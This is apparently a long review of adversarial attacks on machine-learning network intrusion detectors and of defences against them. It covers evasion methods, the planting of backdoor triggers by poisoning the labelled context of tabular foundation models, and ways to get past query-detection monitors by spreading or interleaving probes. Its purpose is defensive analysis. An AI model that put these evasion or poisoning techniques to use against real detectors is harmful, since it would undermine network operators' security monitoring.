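Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Sneaking Through Security*, address this with an attack that alters only outgoing packets while the flow is in progress. The difficulty is that the detector judges features of a flow whose later packets do not exist yet. Their attack therefore predicts these features with a Kalman filter, which corrects each prediction by part of its latest error:

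new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

If the predicted mean packet size is 200 bytes, the measured value is 260 and *K* is 0.25, the new estimate is 215. A software agent then decides how to alter the next outgoing packet, choosing from a fixed list of permitted operations. It learns by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the long-run value *Q* of taking an action *a* in a situation *s*:

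*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

The reward *r* depends on the classifier's verdict, *s*′ is the situation that follows, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. An action can therefore be worth taking even if it leads to a reward only several packets later.

Tan and colleagues' attack evaded most of the classifiers at least 64.2% of the time, and some more than 90% of the time. The phrase "most classifiers" implies that it did worse against others. They also tested a defence that adjusts the detection threshold as conditions change, and report that it improved recall by at least 76.4%. The attacker needs the classifier's verdicts while the agent is training, which are easy to get in a laboratory but difficult to get from a detector that only sends alerts to its own staff.

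*A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) presents NetMasquerade, an attack that also uses the detector's verdicts without scores. It succeeded in more than 96.65% of cases against six detection methods in 80 scenarios. It could also evade detectors with certified robustness, because the certificates cover only changes smaller than a given radius.

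Hajizadeh, Golchin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepRed*, go furthest in requiring that the attack still work. They criticise earlier researchers for assuming unrealistic attackers, for altering flows when malicious activity happens in packets, and for failing to keep the attack functional. Their scenario begins after a break-in. A program on a compromised machine connects to the attacker's server, receives commands and sends back results (command and control). The attacker has to keep this channel open while exploring the network and copying files out of it.

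In DeepRed, by Hajizadeh and colleagues, the attacker doesn't know the detector's features, training data or design. The attacker first collects verdicts, for instance from a similar commercial product, and trains a substitute model on them. A generative adversarial network (a pair of neural networks trained against each other) then proposes feature changes that fool the substitute and follow the rules of TCP/IP. The control program applies the successful changes to its own traffic, for example by padding packets or adding new ones. In the most restricted version, it may alter only one feature, using a single packet.

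The test covered a random forest, a nearest-neighbour classifier, a CNN, and the research systems FlowTransformer and SSCL-IDS. These five detectors differ in features, training data and processing, so an evasion had to work across different designs. The attack remained functional and reduced detection rates by up to 20%.

That effect is much smaller than most of the others, and "up to" makes it the attacker's best case. If detection fell from 95% to 75% and the detector judged each connection independently, an intruder who opened ten connections would have less than a one in 900,000 chance of escaping notice. But connections from the same program resemble one another, so the detector may well flag all of them or none. The chance of escaping would then be closer to one in four, and the intruder's best option would be to find a pattern that passes and keep using it.

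Unlike the password guesser, DeepRed's attacker controls both ends of the connection. Three of the five features that Hajizadeh and colleagues list as targets describe traffic from the server to the compromised machine. Debicha and colleagues classed received packets and bytes as beyond the attacker's control, which holds when the server belongs to the victim but not when it belongs to the attacker.

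### How much of the risk is real

The main studies compare as follows.

| Study | Information from the detector | What changed | Detectors | Had to work as an attack? | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raj and colleagues | Gradients of the neural networks | All features | Random forest, LSTM, CNN | No | Forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to 27% |
| Nassiri and colleagues | Probabilities | All features | TabPFN-2.5, TabICL, XGBoost | No | Up to 54 points more changed verdicts than noise |
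| Ennaji and colleagues, 2025 | Side channels, about 5,000 measurements | Four features | Random forest | No | Recall fell from 97% to 44% |
| Debicha and colleagues | None | Duration, packets and bytes sent | Conventional classifiers for connected devices | Designed to | Altered traffic evaded the detectors |
| Ennaji and colleagues, 2026 | None | Packet timing in recordings | Random forest, neural network, XGBoost | Not tested | From 0 to 96% of windows, depending on the attack |
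| Tan and colleagues | Verdicts during training | Outgoing packets of live flows | Several classifiers | Live traffic | At least 64.2% evasion on most |
| Hajizadeh and colleagues | Verdicts, to train a substitute | Packets of a control channel | Five of different designs | Yes | Detection reduced by up to 20% |

The effects in the last column are not on a common scale, but the attack with the strictest requirements has a modest reported effect, while some of the largest reported effects come from attacks that edit numbers freely. Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras also alter traffic features in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, so the same caution applies to their attacks.

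Ennaji and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on the same recordings of backdoor traffic. One moved packets, and the other edited the features and repeatedly queried a random forest for its confidence. The feature-editing attack succeeded more often but needed 29,120 queries. For the other kinds of attack traffic, it needed between 10 and 328,870. A defender who logs requests would notice thousands of near-identical ones.

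The researchers also checked whether each altered window obeyed basic arithmetic, such as the relation between the number of packets, the time they span and the gaps between them. Between 44 and 67% of the windows with edited features failed. This probably overstates how many were impossible, because the check also rejects some valid windows. With ransomware traffic, up to 48% of the windows failed after the researchers had only moved real packets, which always produces a possible window. Even so, a substantial share of the "successful" evasions may describe traffic that could not exist.

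Success rates on edited features can also overstate the risk because the edits may change features the attacker doesn't control or break the attack. The classifier's output doesn't show whether the attack still works, so a password guess that no longer reaches the login server counts as a successful evasion.

Tests that edit features can also understate the risk, because most allow only small changes. A detector that withstands every change up to ε = 0.1 may still fail against crude padding that exceeds this limit. Certified radii have the same limitation.

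An attacker who respects the constraints can still pad, delay or split the traffic, but this takes more time or bandwidth. Trying 10,000 passwords takes 71 minutes at 140 attempts a minute, and more than three days at an inconspicuous two a minute. A patient intruder can wait that long, but an attacker cannot slow a flood in the same way, because its volume does the damage. A flood of one gigabit per second in packets of 800 bytes needs about 156,000 packets a second. If a flow looks ordinary only below 100 packets a second, the attacker needs more than 1,500 flows at once, which makes the number of connections conspicuous instead.

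Realistic evasion is therefore a greater threat to detectors of quiet intrusions than to detectors of floods. The threat is greatest for detectors of command-and-control traffic, because the attacker writes the software at both ends and can choose what the traffic looks like.

### Poisoning the examples

Nassiri and colleagues also attacked the data the detector learns from. A tabular foundation model receives its labelled examples, called the context, when it is used. Anyone who can insert rows into the context can influence the next classification without changing the model. The context in their experiments had 2,000 flows, half of them attacks.

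The simplest method was to relabel some attack rows as benign. With 5% or 10% of the labels wrong, accuracy on CIC-IDS2017 stayed above 99%. With 20% wrong, TabPFN-2.5 had 98.9% accuracy, while TabICL fell to 88.2% and varied considerably between runs.

A backdoor was far more effective. Nassiri and colleagues added a trigger, an unusual pattern in a few features, to some context rows and labelled those rows benign. They then added the same trigger to malicious flows. With ten poisoned rows among 2,000, TabPFN-2.5 classified 95.9% of the triggered attacks in CIC-IDS2017 as benign, and TabICL 99.7%. With 40 or more poisoned rows, both models classified all of the triggered attacks as benign. Accuracy on ordinary flows remained above 99.8% even with 400 poisoned rows, so a routine accuracy check would not reveal the backdoor.

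The strongest trigger used values ten standard deviations above the average for each chosen feature. Simple input validation might reject such rows, although some traffic features do reach extreme values naturally. The researchers also wrote the trigger directly into the features and did not show that an attacker could send packets that produce it, so their warning about evasion applies here as well.

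XGBoost let none of the triggered attacks through, but this does not show that it resists backdoors, because Nassiri and colleagues had trained it on clean data to check that the effect came from the context. They cite Pleiter and colleagues, who implanted strong backdoors in XGBoost by poisoning its training data.

Nassiri and colleagues tested an attacker who could only choose among genuine, correctly labelled rows. They filled up to 20% of the context with the flows most similar to the opposite class, expecting this to blur the boundary between classes. Accuracy did not fall systematically on either dataset, even for the test flows closest to the boundary. They limit this conclusion to the one selection method they tried.

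Whether the backdoor is practical depends on how rows enter the context. The attacker needs rows with a benign label, so a decoy that labels every session "attack" does not help. A detector that takes its benign examples from recent traffic is more vulnerable. Suppose it draws 1,000 of them at random from a day with a billion benign flows. To supply ten of them, the attacker would have to send about 1% of the day's flows, or 10 million. A small network of infected machines could easily send that many, about 116 connections a second, though the operator might notice so many flows with the same odd pattern. Poisoning took more resources at the internet exchanges discussed earlier for an attacker who wanted to hide floods, because the exchange drew its benign examples from many targets.

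## Experiments with hardened detectors

Defenders can run the attacks from the previous section against their own detector before an outsider does. They can then retrain it on the altered flows that evaded it, combine the votes of several models, or add a second detector for signs of manipulation or probing. Unlike certified robustness, these methods come with no proof, so the evidence for them is only as strong as the attacks that researchers tried.

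### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's weights θ to reduce its average error on recorded flows. Adversarial training reduces its error on the worst version of each flow that an attacker could produce. Madry and colleagues gave the standard formula in 2017:

min_θ E[ max_(‖δ‖ ≤ ε) *L*(*f*(*x* + δ; θ), *y*) ]

Here *x* is a flow's features, *y* its correct label, *f* the classifier, *L* its error, δ a change to the features no larger than ε, and E the average over all training flows.

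Each training step uses a small batch of labelled flows. The software holds the weights fixed and searches for the permitted change to each flow that increases the error most, usually by following the gradient for several small steps. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on these altered flows. It searches again for the next batch because the worst changes may be different under the new weights.

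In the earlier example, larger packets could cut the password-guessing flow's score from 0.97 to 0.88. In logistic regression training, an attack flow changes the weights in proportion to 1 minus its score, so the altered flow changes them about four times as much as the original (0.12 against 0.03).

The finished detector runs at its usual speed, but ten search steps per flow make training take about eleven times as much computation. A large ε can also raise the false positive rate, because the classifier has to treat a wider region around each attack as malicious, and some benign flows lie there. A small ε does not prepare the detector for an attacker who adds more padding. Decision trees have no gradient, so defenders who use them must search for altered flows by trial and error or reuse those made for a neural network.

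### Tiki-Taka: attacks on three neural networks

Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras (2020) studied both attacks and defences in *Tiki-Taka*, and believed their defences were the first against adversarial attacks on a NIDS. The figures here come from the later journal version, which added a second dataset.

Zhang and colleagues trained three neural networks on CSE-CIC-IDS2018: a plain feed-forward network, a CNN, and a CNN with LSTM layers. Each was 98.7% accurate and caught about 95% of the attacks. The simulated attacker knew nothing about the networks and learned only whether each flow passed. The researchers ran five attack algorithms from image recognition on 50,000 malicious flows, with at most 5,217 of any one attack type. The algorithms could alter 22 of the 65 features, each by at most 20%, and averages had to stay consistent with minimums and maximums.

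The best attacks succeeded on 35.7% of the flows. Zhang and colleagues describe the attacks as altering only time-based features, but six of the 22 features count packets or bytes. The attacks changed the number of packets sent more than any other feature, by 11.5% on average, and barely changed the features for active and idle periods. The stated rules do not require counts to be whole numbers. Adding or removing one packet in a four-packet flow changes the count by 25%, which exceeds the 20% limit, so some of the successful flows may be impossible to send. Several of the 22 features also describe the server's packets, which the attacker does not control.

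Evasion rates depended heavily on the attack type and the model. Up to 99% of the flows from one slow denial-of-service tool evaded the feed-forward network, but almost none evaded the CNN. Liu and Patras found that this class, like one other, contained only packets that open or reset connections, so the networks had little to learn from.

### Voting and retraining

The first defence lets a flow pass only if all three networks classify it as benign. The second, ensemble adversarial training, is a one-off form of adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues altered 250,000 malicious flows with three gradient attacks on each network, which produced 3.45 million successful variants, and retrained the networks on the original data plus these variants. The third, query detection, blocks addresses that appear to be probing.

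| Detector | Attack success, no retraining | After retraining | With query detection too | False positive rate before retraining | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 34% | 23% | 5% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| CNN | 20% | 14% | 5% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| CNN with LSTM | 27% | 20% | 5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Vote of all three | 11% | 12% | 5% | 0.7% | 1.1% |

(Success rates are averages over the five attacks, for detectors that only separate attacks from benign traffic. The false positive rates follow from the reported precision and recall and the share of attacks in the dataset.)

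Voting resisted attacks considerably better than most of the single models. If the three networks failed independently, attacks that beat them 34%, 20% and 27% of the time would beat all three only 1.8% of the time. The real figure was 11%, because models trained on the same data share weaknesses. Of the altered flows that fooled the CNN, 70% also fooled the feed-forward network. The networks also mostly misclassify the same benign flows, so voting adds few false alarms. Voting requires running three models instead of one. Zhang and colleagues ran the attacks directly against the vote, so the attacker could adapt to its verdicts.

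Retraining reduced attack success by less. According to the charted values, the average success rate fell by 5.78 percentage points, to about 17%, although the journal text gives 5.78% as the rate it "drops to". The success rate of NES, an attack that estimates the gradient from many probes, rose from 6.3% to 18.8% against the CNN with LSTM layers. The researchers had made the variants once, against the old networks, so the retraining did not cover weaknesses that the new weights introduced. To address this problem, full adversarial training repeats the search for variants at every step.

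Voting and retraining together also had nearly twice the false positive rate of a single network. At a billion flows a day, that is about 5 million extra false alarms. This increase did not appear on the second dataset, CIC-IDS2017, where retraining raised the vote's precision from 96.3% to 98.4%.

Zhang and colleagues report that the three defences together restore detection to nearly 100% against most kinds of malicious traffic. The main exception is infiltration, in which an intruder already inside the network explores it. Most of the remaining evasions took only one probe, so the detector had missed the flow before anyone altered it. Infiltration flows made up 10.4% of the sample, and more than half of them counted as evasions. They account for about 6 percentage points of the original 35.7% evasion rate and nearly all of the evasions that remained with the defences in place. Detection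 of infiltration rose above 97% when the researchers restored the total time between the server's packets, a feature they had removed because the attack's changes might affect it.

The evaluation covers new attack algorithms but not new kinds of malicious traffic. The researchers trained the neural networks on variants from gradient attacks and then tested them against algorithms that use only the detector's verdicts, but all 14 types of malicious traffic appeared in both training and testing. For CIC-IDS2017, they trained new neural networks, so that result does not show that a hardened detector remains effective on another computer network.

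### Detecting the probing itself

All five attack algorithms send many similar flows and check which ones pass. The Pointwise attack, for example, adds random changes to a flow until it passes, then restores the original features one at a time, keeping each restored value if the flow still passes. Query detection looks for such series of similar flows. Zhang and colleagues adapted the method from work on image classifiers by Chen, Carlini and Wagner.

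The system stores up to 500 recent flows for each source address. A neural network called a similarity encoder reduces each flow to three numbers. Zhang and colleagues trained it to place a flow close to a copy of itself with random noise added, and to place unrelated flows far apart. When a new flow arrives, the system averages its distance to the 200 nearest stored flows from the same address. If the average is below 0.00157, the system treats the address as a prober and can block it immediately or after a short delay. A delay makes it harder for the attacker to work out which flow triggered the detection, and a decoy could hide the detection altogether.

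The system caught four of the attacks at the 201st flow, the earliest the rule allows, and the fifth by about the 208th. It raised no false alarms on simulated streams drawn from the training data, but those streams are easier than real ones because they mix flows from many machines, while a single real address often sends similar flows. For example, a camera that reports to a server once a minute sends 201 nearly identical flows in 3 hours and 20 minutes. An attacker who doesn't try to evade detection can also trigger the rule. The password guesser in the earlier example, at 140 attempts a minute, would reach the limit in about a minute and a half.

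Storing the encoder's three numbers for each flow takes about 6 kilobytes for 500 flows, or 6 gigabytes for a million addresses with 500 flows each. The computation needed to search an address's stored flows has a fixed maximum, but it adds to the classifier's own.

The limit applies to each address, so an attacker can spread the probes:

| Attack | Average success | Average probes per successful evasion | Addresses needed at 200 probes each |
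|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 30.9% | 357 | 2 |
| Opt-Attack | 26.1% | 9,496 | 48 |
| Boundary | 30.2% | 29,793 | 149 |
| HopSkipJump | 30.5% | 54,093 | 271 |
| NES | 16.7% | 94,905 | 475 |

(Averages over the three networks without defences. The last column is the third divided by 200.)

The Pointwise attack, which has the highest success rate, needs only two addresses. Even 475 addresses are feasible for an attacker who controls a modest number of infected machines. Slow probing also works if the system forgets old flows. If the system remembers flows for one day, an attacker who sends fewer than 200 probes a day from one address never triggers the rule and can send 357 probes in two days.

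The attacker can also hide the probes among unrelated flows. Zhang and colleagues anticipated this and made the buffer larger than the 200 neighbours they compare. But if the attacker sends three unrelated flows for every two probes, the buffer holds only about 200 similar flows, and a slightly higher share of unrelated flows keeps the number below 200. At the three-to-two ratio, the Pointwise attack needs roughly 540 unrelated flows. The attacks in the reported tests took none of these precautions, so the tests did not show how well query detection works against an adaptive attacker.

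Later research on image classifiers suggests that such a test might favour the attacker. Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, studied newer defences that also reject similar queries. Their attacker first sends queries to learn what the defence counts as similar, then spaces later queries just far enough apart to avoid rejection. This raised the attack's success rate from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. Network traffic is harder to adjust than images, so the figures may not carry over, but the method needs only the detector's verdicts, which blocking reveals. Query detection also does nothing against attackers who send no probes, such as those who train a surrogate model on their own traffic.

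### Detectors of manipulated traffic

A separate detector can instead look for traces that the manipulation leaves in the traffic. Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, built two detectors against an attack called PANDA. Swain and colleagues, who published PANDA in 2024, encode 235 consecutive packets as an image in which each row is a packet and each column is one bit of its addresses, ports, length or arrival gap. An autoencoder trained on images of benign traffic flags images that it reconstructs badly. The attacker trains a copy of this autoencoder and uses the fast gradient sign method to change only the 32 columns that hold the arrival gaps.

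The first detector measures where the reconstruction error lies:

*S* = error in the 32 gap columns / error in all columns

On traffic from surveillance cameras, *S* averaged 0.037 for unaltered images and 0.32 for altered ones. The detector flags any image with *S* of 0.16 or higher. It missed 111 of 39,058 altered images and flagged 2 of 39,058 unaltered ones. The second detector, a small autoencoder that takes only the gaps as input, missed 19 of 1,342 altered windows and flagged 1 of 1,342 unaltered ones.

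These results probably make both detectors look more useful than they are. The attack moves each bit by 0.5, so a bit either stays the same or becomes 0.5. Real packets contain only 0s and 1s, so a simple check for other values would find most of the altered images. When Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the altered traffic as packets, they had to round the gaps to whole microseconds and keep the timestamps in order, and the autoencoder's scores returned almost to their original malicious level. The first detector therefore catches a manipulation that exists only in memory. The second works on the saved packets, but the original NIDS would catch most of those anyway.

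The false alarm rates are also uncertain. Bunzel and Siwakoti made one altered image from each attack image and report equal numbers of altered and unaltered images. The unaltered images may therefore be mostly the original attacks, which are little help in estimating how often the detectors would flag ordinary users. On one smart light bulb, the first detector caught only 28% of altered port scans and 24% of altered service scans, which is not apparent from the overall average.

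Bunzel and Siwakoti assume the attacker does not know about the detectors. They acknowledge that an attacker who changed ports or packet lengths, instead of the gaps between packets, might evade both detectors. They tested one attack method on one dataset of household devices.

### Retraining against attackers that learn

Ioannou, Christophorou and colleagues (2026) harden a detector through repeated rounds of attack and defence in *Adaptive active-defense hardening of ML-based NIDS against RL-driven adversaries*. They train a detector, then use reinforcement learning to train an agent to evade it. They add the flows that get through to the training data, labelled as attacks, and fine-tune the detector. The new version replaces the old one only if its F1 score improves and its false positive rate stays within a limit, both on ordinary data and on altered flows held back from training.

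The data came from DReLAB, a collection of benign flows and botnet flows that other learning agents had already altered. On a test set of 406,020 flows, two of the three main detectors made no errors, and the third, XGBoost, made 20. After the agents trained against these fixed detectors, F1 on the attack flows fell to 0.0000 for every pairing of agent and detector. After the hardening cycle, the best configuration had an F1 of 1.0000.

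The fall to zero is less informative than it looks, because Ioannou and colleagues write at one point that they evaluate each agent on the successful evasions it generates. If the test contains only flows that evaded the detector, the detector scores zero even if most of the agent's attempts failed. Their procedure calculates the final F1 on the ordinary test set, where two detectors had scored 1.0000 before any attack, and measures robustness to fresh attacks separately. The rise from 0 to 1 therefore does not compare results on the same flows before and after hardening.

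Ioannou and colleagues acknowledge that the attackers had unusual freedom. The attackers received the detector's exact probability after each try and could change all 39 features independently. Each step could move a feature by at most a tenth of its range, but an attempt allowed ten steps and the researchers state no limit on the total change, so a feature could cross its whole range. They report that the collapse also occurred with three or five steps and with changes restricted to features an attacker could plausibly influence, though the attackers became less efficient.

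These agents adapt by learning from the current detector's responses. But the published procedure trains the agent before hardening the detector, and further training against the hardened version is only an optional new cycle. A detector that resists the agent it has just learned from may still fail against the same agent after more training. The comparison also doesn't show that repeated retraining beats one-off adversarial training, because the "static" detectors were trained once, without the agents' flows. One of them, the discriminator of a generative adversarial network, had trained against a generator of artificial flows, and its F1 fell to zero like the others'.

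The most efficient attack agent took about 17 minutes and 0.11 kilowatt-hours on average, and the slowest needed 15 times as much for the same result. In one comparison, a full update cycle with the most efficient agent took 5 to 23 hours, depending on how the researchers prepared the data. An operator could therefore complete one to four cycles a day, and an attacker with access to the detector's scores could find a new evasion well before the next update.

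The framework can include a second detector that screens for altered flows and helps select them for retraining. The best of four versions caught about 99% of flows from the strongest agent and flagged 4% of benign flows. Ioannou and colleagues calculate that this would produce 40,000 false alerts a day on a network with a million benign flows a day. They suggest a threshold with a false positive rate of 0.1%, but the 99% detection rate applies to the looser threshold. On a live network, benign flows that this detector wrongly flagged could enter the retraining data as attacks, which would train the main detector to flag more benign flows. The framework allows analysts to check a sample of the data before retraining.

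They repeated the cycle on CIC-IDS2017 with similar results, but they trained on that dataset. In the main experiment, the attack flows used for training, attack and testing were all altered botnet traffic, so it did not test whether hardening against disguised botnets helps to detect a disguised port scan.

### Removing planted triggers

Retraining gives an attacker another chance to poison the detector. The backdoors that Nassiri and colleagues planted hardly affected accuracy on ordinary flows, so checking only F1 and the false positive rate before accepting a new version would probably have missed them.

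*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2024) addresses attackers who plant a trigger without changing any labels. Such an attacker could send harmless flows that share an odd pattern, such as an unusual combination of packet sizes. These flows are correctly labeled benign, so checking the labels does not help. The detector learns to associate the pattern with benign traffic, and the attacker later adds it to malicious flows.

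The defence relies on the poisoned flows resembling one another. It groups training flows that lie close together in a chosen subset of features, then scores the groups over several rounds, isolating suspicious ones as it goes. Severi and colleagues designed it to preserve the model's usefulness and tested it on network flows and malware, using gradient-boosted trees and neural networks. It works on the training data, so it adds no delay when the detector classifies traffic.

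An attacker who knows the method would try to keep the poisoned rows from forming a group. Ten poisoned rows among 2,000 were enough in Nassiri and colleagues' experiment, and a method that looks for dense groups may treat so few rows as noise. The attacker could also vary the other features so that the poisoned flows share only the trigger, and the defence would then have to include the trigger's features in its chosen subset to find them. The defence can also remove too much. Rare but legitimate traffic, such as the monthly file transfer in the first section, also forms small, unusual groups, and a detector trained without it is more likely to flag it later.

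## Field evidence: incidents, deployed products and surveys of practitioners

In the evasion experiments described so far, researchers attacked detectors they had trained or set up themselves. There is much less evidence about real attackers, and most of it concerns other targets, such as detectors of phishing pages (fake login pages that steal passwords) and malicious files.

### Do attackers compute gradients?

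Many attacks in the research literature follow the gradient of a detector's score or estimate it from many probes. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), a group that includes researchers from Meta and the security company Norton, argue that real attackers prefer simple tactics, which take less effort and often work. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thinks the optimisation takes little effort and the hard part is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no recognisable traces.

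They also reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning, published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 89% considered only neural networks and 63% used images. Only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection, so this literature offers little evidence about network traffic.

Their case for simple tactics rests on three case studies. At Facebook, a spammer must get past four layers of defence. The first looks for bots and scripts, the second checks whether the account is fake or stolen, and the third tracks how fast the account acts and with whom it interacts. Only the last layer classifies the content itself, the part most research papers attack. Separate software then chooses a response, such as banning the user, deleting the post, showing a CAPTCHA, or waiting. A blocked spammer doesn't learn which layer reacted, and the same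 post may get different responses at different times.

Layers alone would not slow a careful prober much. If each of the four layers had one clear threshold with 1,000 possible positions and always responded in the same way, a spammer could start from behaviour that passes all four, change one thing at a time, and locate every threshold in about 40 answers. The changing and delayed responses and the layer that blocks rapid automated queries do more to protect Facebook. The case study explains why probing Facebook is difficult, but it doesn't report how often spammers succeed anyway.

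The phishing case study examines real attacks using logs that a security company shared from a commercial detector, which combines several image classifiers. In July 2022, the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs and passed 9,174 uncertain ones to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 pages that someone might have altered to fool the detector. The most common tricks, none of which requires computing a gradient, were changing the style of the impersonated company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Sixteen pages left out the company's name altogether.

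The way the researchers chose the pages favours this result. An attacker who optimises a page aims for a confident "harmless" verdict, and pages that got one never reached the analysts. The researchers picked the 100 pages by eye, so they would have missed changes too small to see. The study shows that crude tricks trouble a commercial detector, but not that they account for most successful evasions. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out gradient methods even for the 100 pages. They also searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

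The third case study is a contest held in 2021. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages, without changing how they looked, so that seven detectors each gave them a phishing probability below 0.1. Four teams succeeded completely, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning team used only 32 queries per page, but it had two people and finished on the last of the contest's 42 days. The third-place contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners had waited to see how many queries their rivals used, so the 42 days overstate their work. The team that used 9,982 queries had probably automated the search and spent little human effort.

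The contest shows that an expert can use knowledge in place of probes. The most efficient attack that Zhang and colleagues ran on network detectors needed 357 probes per evasion, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. The contestants also saw exact probabilities, which someone probing a network does not see.

### From phishing pages to network traffic

Network intruders also have simple ways to try to evade a detector. They can guess passwords more slowly, switch to new source addresses, or use a different port, all without computing a gradient or even seeing the detector's output. Some attack tools have a configuration file in which the operator can change how their traffic looks. Someone who wants to get past a threshold on connections per minute will probably try slowing down long before training a surrogate model.

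Guessing may work less well on traffic than on pictures, however. A phisher can look at a logo and sense that blurring it will confuse the software, but few people can look at a flow record and tell which number led to its detection. Changing one feature of the traffic also changes others. On the other hand, a phishing page has to convince a person, which limits how far the phisher can alter it. Nobody looks at the padding in a packet, so an attacker who writes the software at both ends of a connection has more freedom than a phisher.

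A NIDS is also layered. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that it often handles traffic matching a known signature separately, without sending it to a learned model. An attacker who can fool the classifier may therefore still be caught by an old signature and wrongly blame the classifier.

### How much access attackers have

Researchers often assume that an attacker can send a detector thousands of queries or read its parameters. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders can access. The survey ran from April to July 2023, and about 14% of participants worked in cybersecurity.

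| Queries that an outsider can send to the model | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Fewer than 100 | 16% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 5% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7% |
| More than 100,000 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 16% |
| No answer | 19% |

(Rounded, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.)

Most of the evasion papers that Grosse and colleagues used for comparison need between 100 and 1,000 queries, which few participants allow. An attack that takes 357 queries would fit within the limits of the 24% who allow at least 1,000. One that takes 95,000, like the least efficient attack in Zhang and colleagues' tests, would be certain to fit the limits of only about 17%. Only 4.1% of participants let outsiders both send inputs and inspect the model, which a white-box attack requires.

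These shares do not transfer directly to network detectors. The operator of a public server cannot refuse queries, because the detector scores whatever anyone sends, but the sender may not see the result. Of the participants, 7.4% described systems where outsiders can submit inputs but see no outputs, and Grosse and colleagues recommend more research on this combination. A detector that only alerts the operator's staff belongs in this group, while one that blocks traffic immediately is closer to the group that returns outputs, even if it never shows a score.

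Poisoning may be possible even at companies that say outsiders cannot access their training data. In the survey, 72% of respondents said this, but only 47% of this group used no data from public sources, where an attacker could plant examples without touching the company's systems. Most poisoning papers assume that the attacker controls 10 to 30% of the data, which was rare in the survey. But Nassiri and colleagues needed only ten rows among 2,000, or 0.5%, to plant backdoors in a flow detector, so a small share of public data could be enough.

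The participants described the access they knew about, and an attacker may find other ways in. Most participants lived in Europe or North America. Grosse and colleagues estimate a margin of error of around six percentage points. The answers cover all kinds of AI products, including ones for health care and cars.

### When hardening pays

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argued in 2025 that such attacks are improbable in most businesses, and that hardening a model often costs more than it saves. They compare two models. The ordinary one has accuracy *A*, and the hardened one loses some accuracy, *z*. A share *p* of all inputs are deliberate evasions. Every evasion fools the ordinary model, while the hardened model errs on evasions no more often than on other inputs. If an ordinary error costs *c*ₙ and a successful evasion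 costs *c*ₐ, the two models cost the same when

*c*ₙ(1 − *p*)*z* = *c*ₐ*p*(*A* − *z*).

The left side is the cost of the extra errors on ordinary inputs, and the right side is the saving on evasions. With equal costs, this reduces to *z* = *pA*. For a model with 95% accuracy and evasions in 1% of inputs, hardening is worthwhile only if accuracy stays above 94.05%.

The condition is much stricter for networks because attacks are so rare. Suppose that one flow in 100,000 is a deliberate evasion and the ordinary detector is 99.9% accurate. If a missed attack and a false alarm cost the same, the hardened detector can lose only 0.001 percentage points of accuracy, or about 10,000 extra errors in a billion flows. If a missed attack costs 1,000 times as much, it can lose about one percentage point. Whether hardening is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on this cost ratio, which few operators can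 estimate.

Consider a day with a billion flows and 10,000 evasion attempts. At the rates Zhang and colleagues measured for the CNN with LSTM layers, retraining to harden the model would stop about 700 more evasions but add about 3 million false alarms. That would be worthwhile only if a missed evasion did more harm than about 4,000 false alarms. On their other dataset, however, retraining did not add false alarms.

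Raff and colleagues also rate how realistic each kind of attack is against an average company. They call poisoning unrealistic or impractical. They call white-box attacks impractical because an attacker with that much access has easier options. They rate evasion with little or partial knowledge of the model, the main threat to a network detector, as realistic. They based these ratings on their own judgement rather than on counts of attacks.

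Raff and colleagues examined eight well-known cases, none of which involved network traffic. Criminals made money in only one, when fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and faked video to get past a tax office's face recognition and obtained 77 million dollars. In another, researchers took apart an antivirus product from Cylance, found text that it associated with harmless files, and added that text to malware. Raff and colleagues consider a hardened model one of the few workable defences in that case, since any home user can get the product and study it.

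Raff and colleagues advise governments, banks and companies whose models end up in other companies' products to take hardening their models seriously. The last group includes vendors of intrusion detectors. The researchers also expect attacks on the model itself to eventually become the easiest option if companies improve only their other defences.

### Evasion that leaves no record

A successful evasion produces no alert, so a lack of reported evasions may mean only that defenders missed them. Incident databases, casework and product logs all begin with something a person or system noticed. The phishing study had this problem because its pages came from the detector's own list of doubtful cases. Grosse and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they would be to notice an attack. The answers formed a bell curve around 50, and the researchers discarded the question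 as uninformative.

This reply weakens the claim that attackers do not use sophisticated methods, but it isn't evidence that they do, because a missing record fits both views equally well. The reply is also stronger for some attacks than for others. A flood that gets past the detector still takes the target offline, so the victim finds out. An intruder who quietly copies files may never be discovered, so the absence of reports is weakest as evidence about quiet intrusions, which are also the hardest for detectors to catch.

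Raff and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of a model's decisions by hand to put an upper limit on the share of evasions. This takes a lot of labor when attacks are rare. If analysts check *n* randomly chosen flows that the detector passed and find nothing malicious, they can be 95% confident that less than about 3/*n* of all passed flows are malicious. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 flows and find nothing malicious. At a minute each, one person would need 625 eight-hour days.

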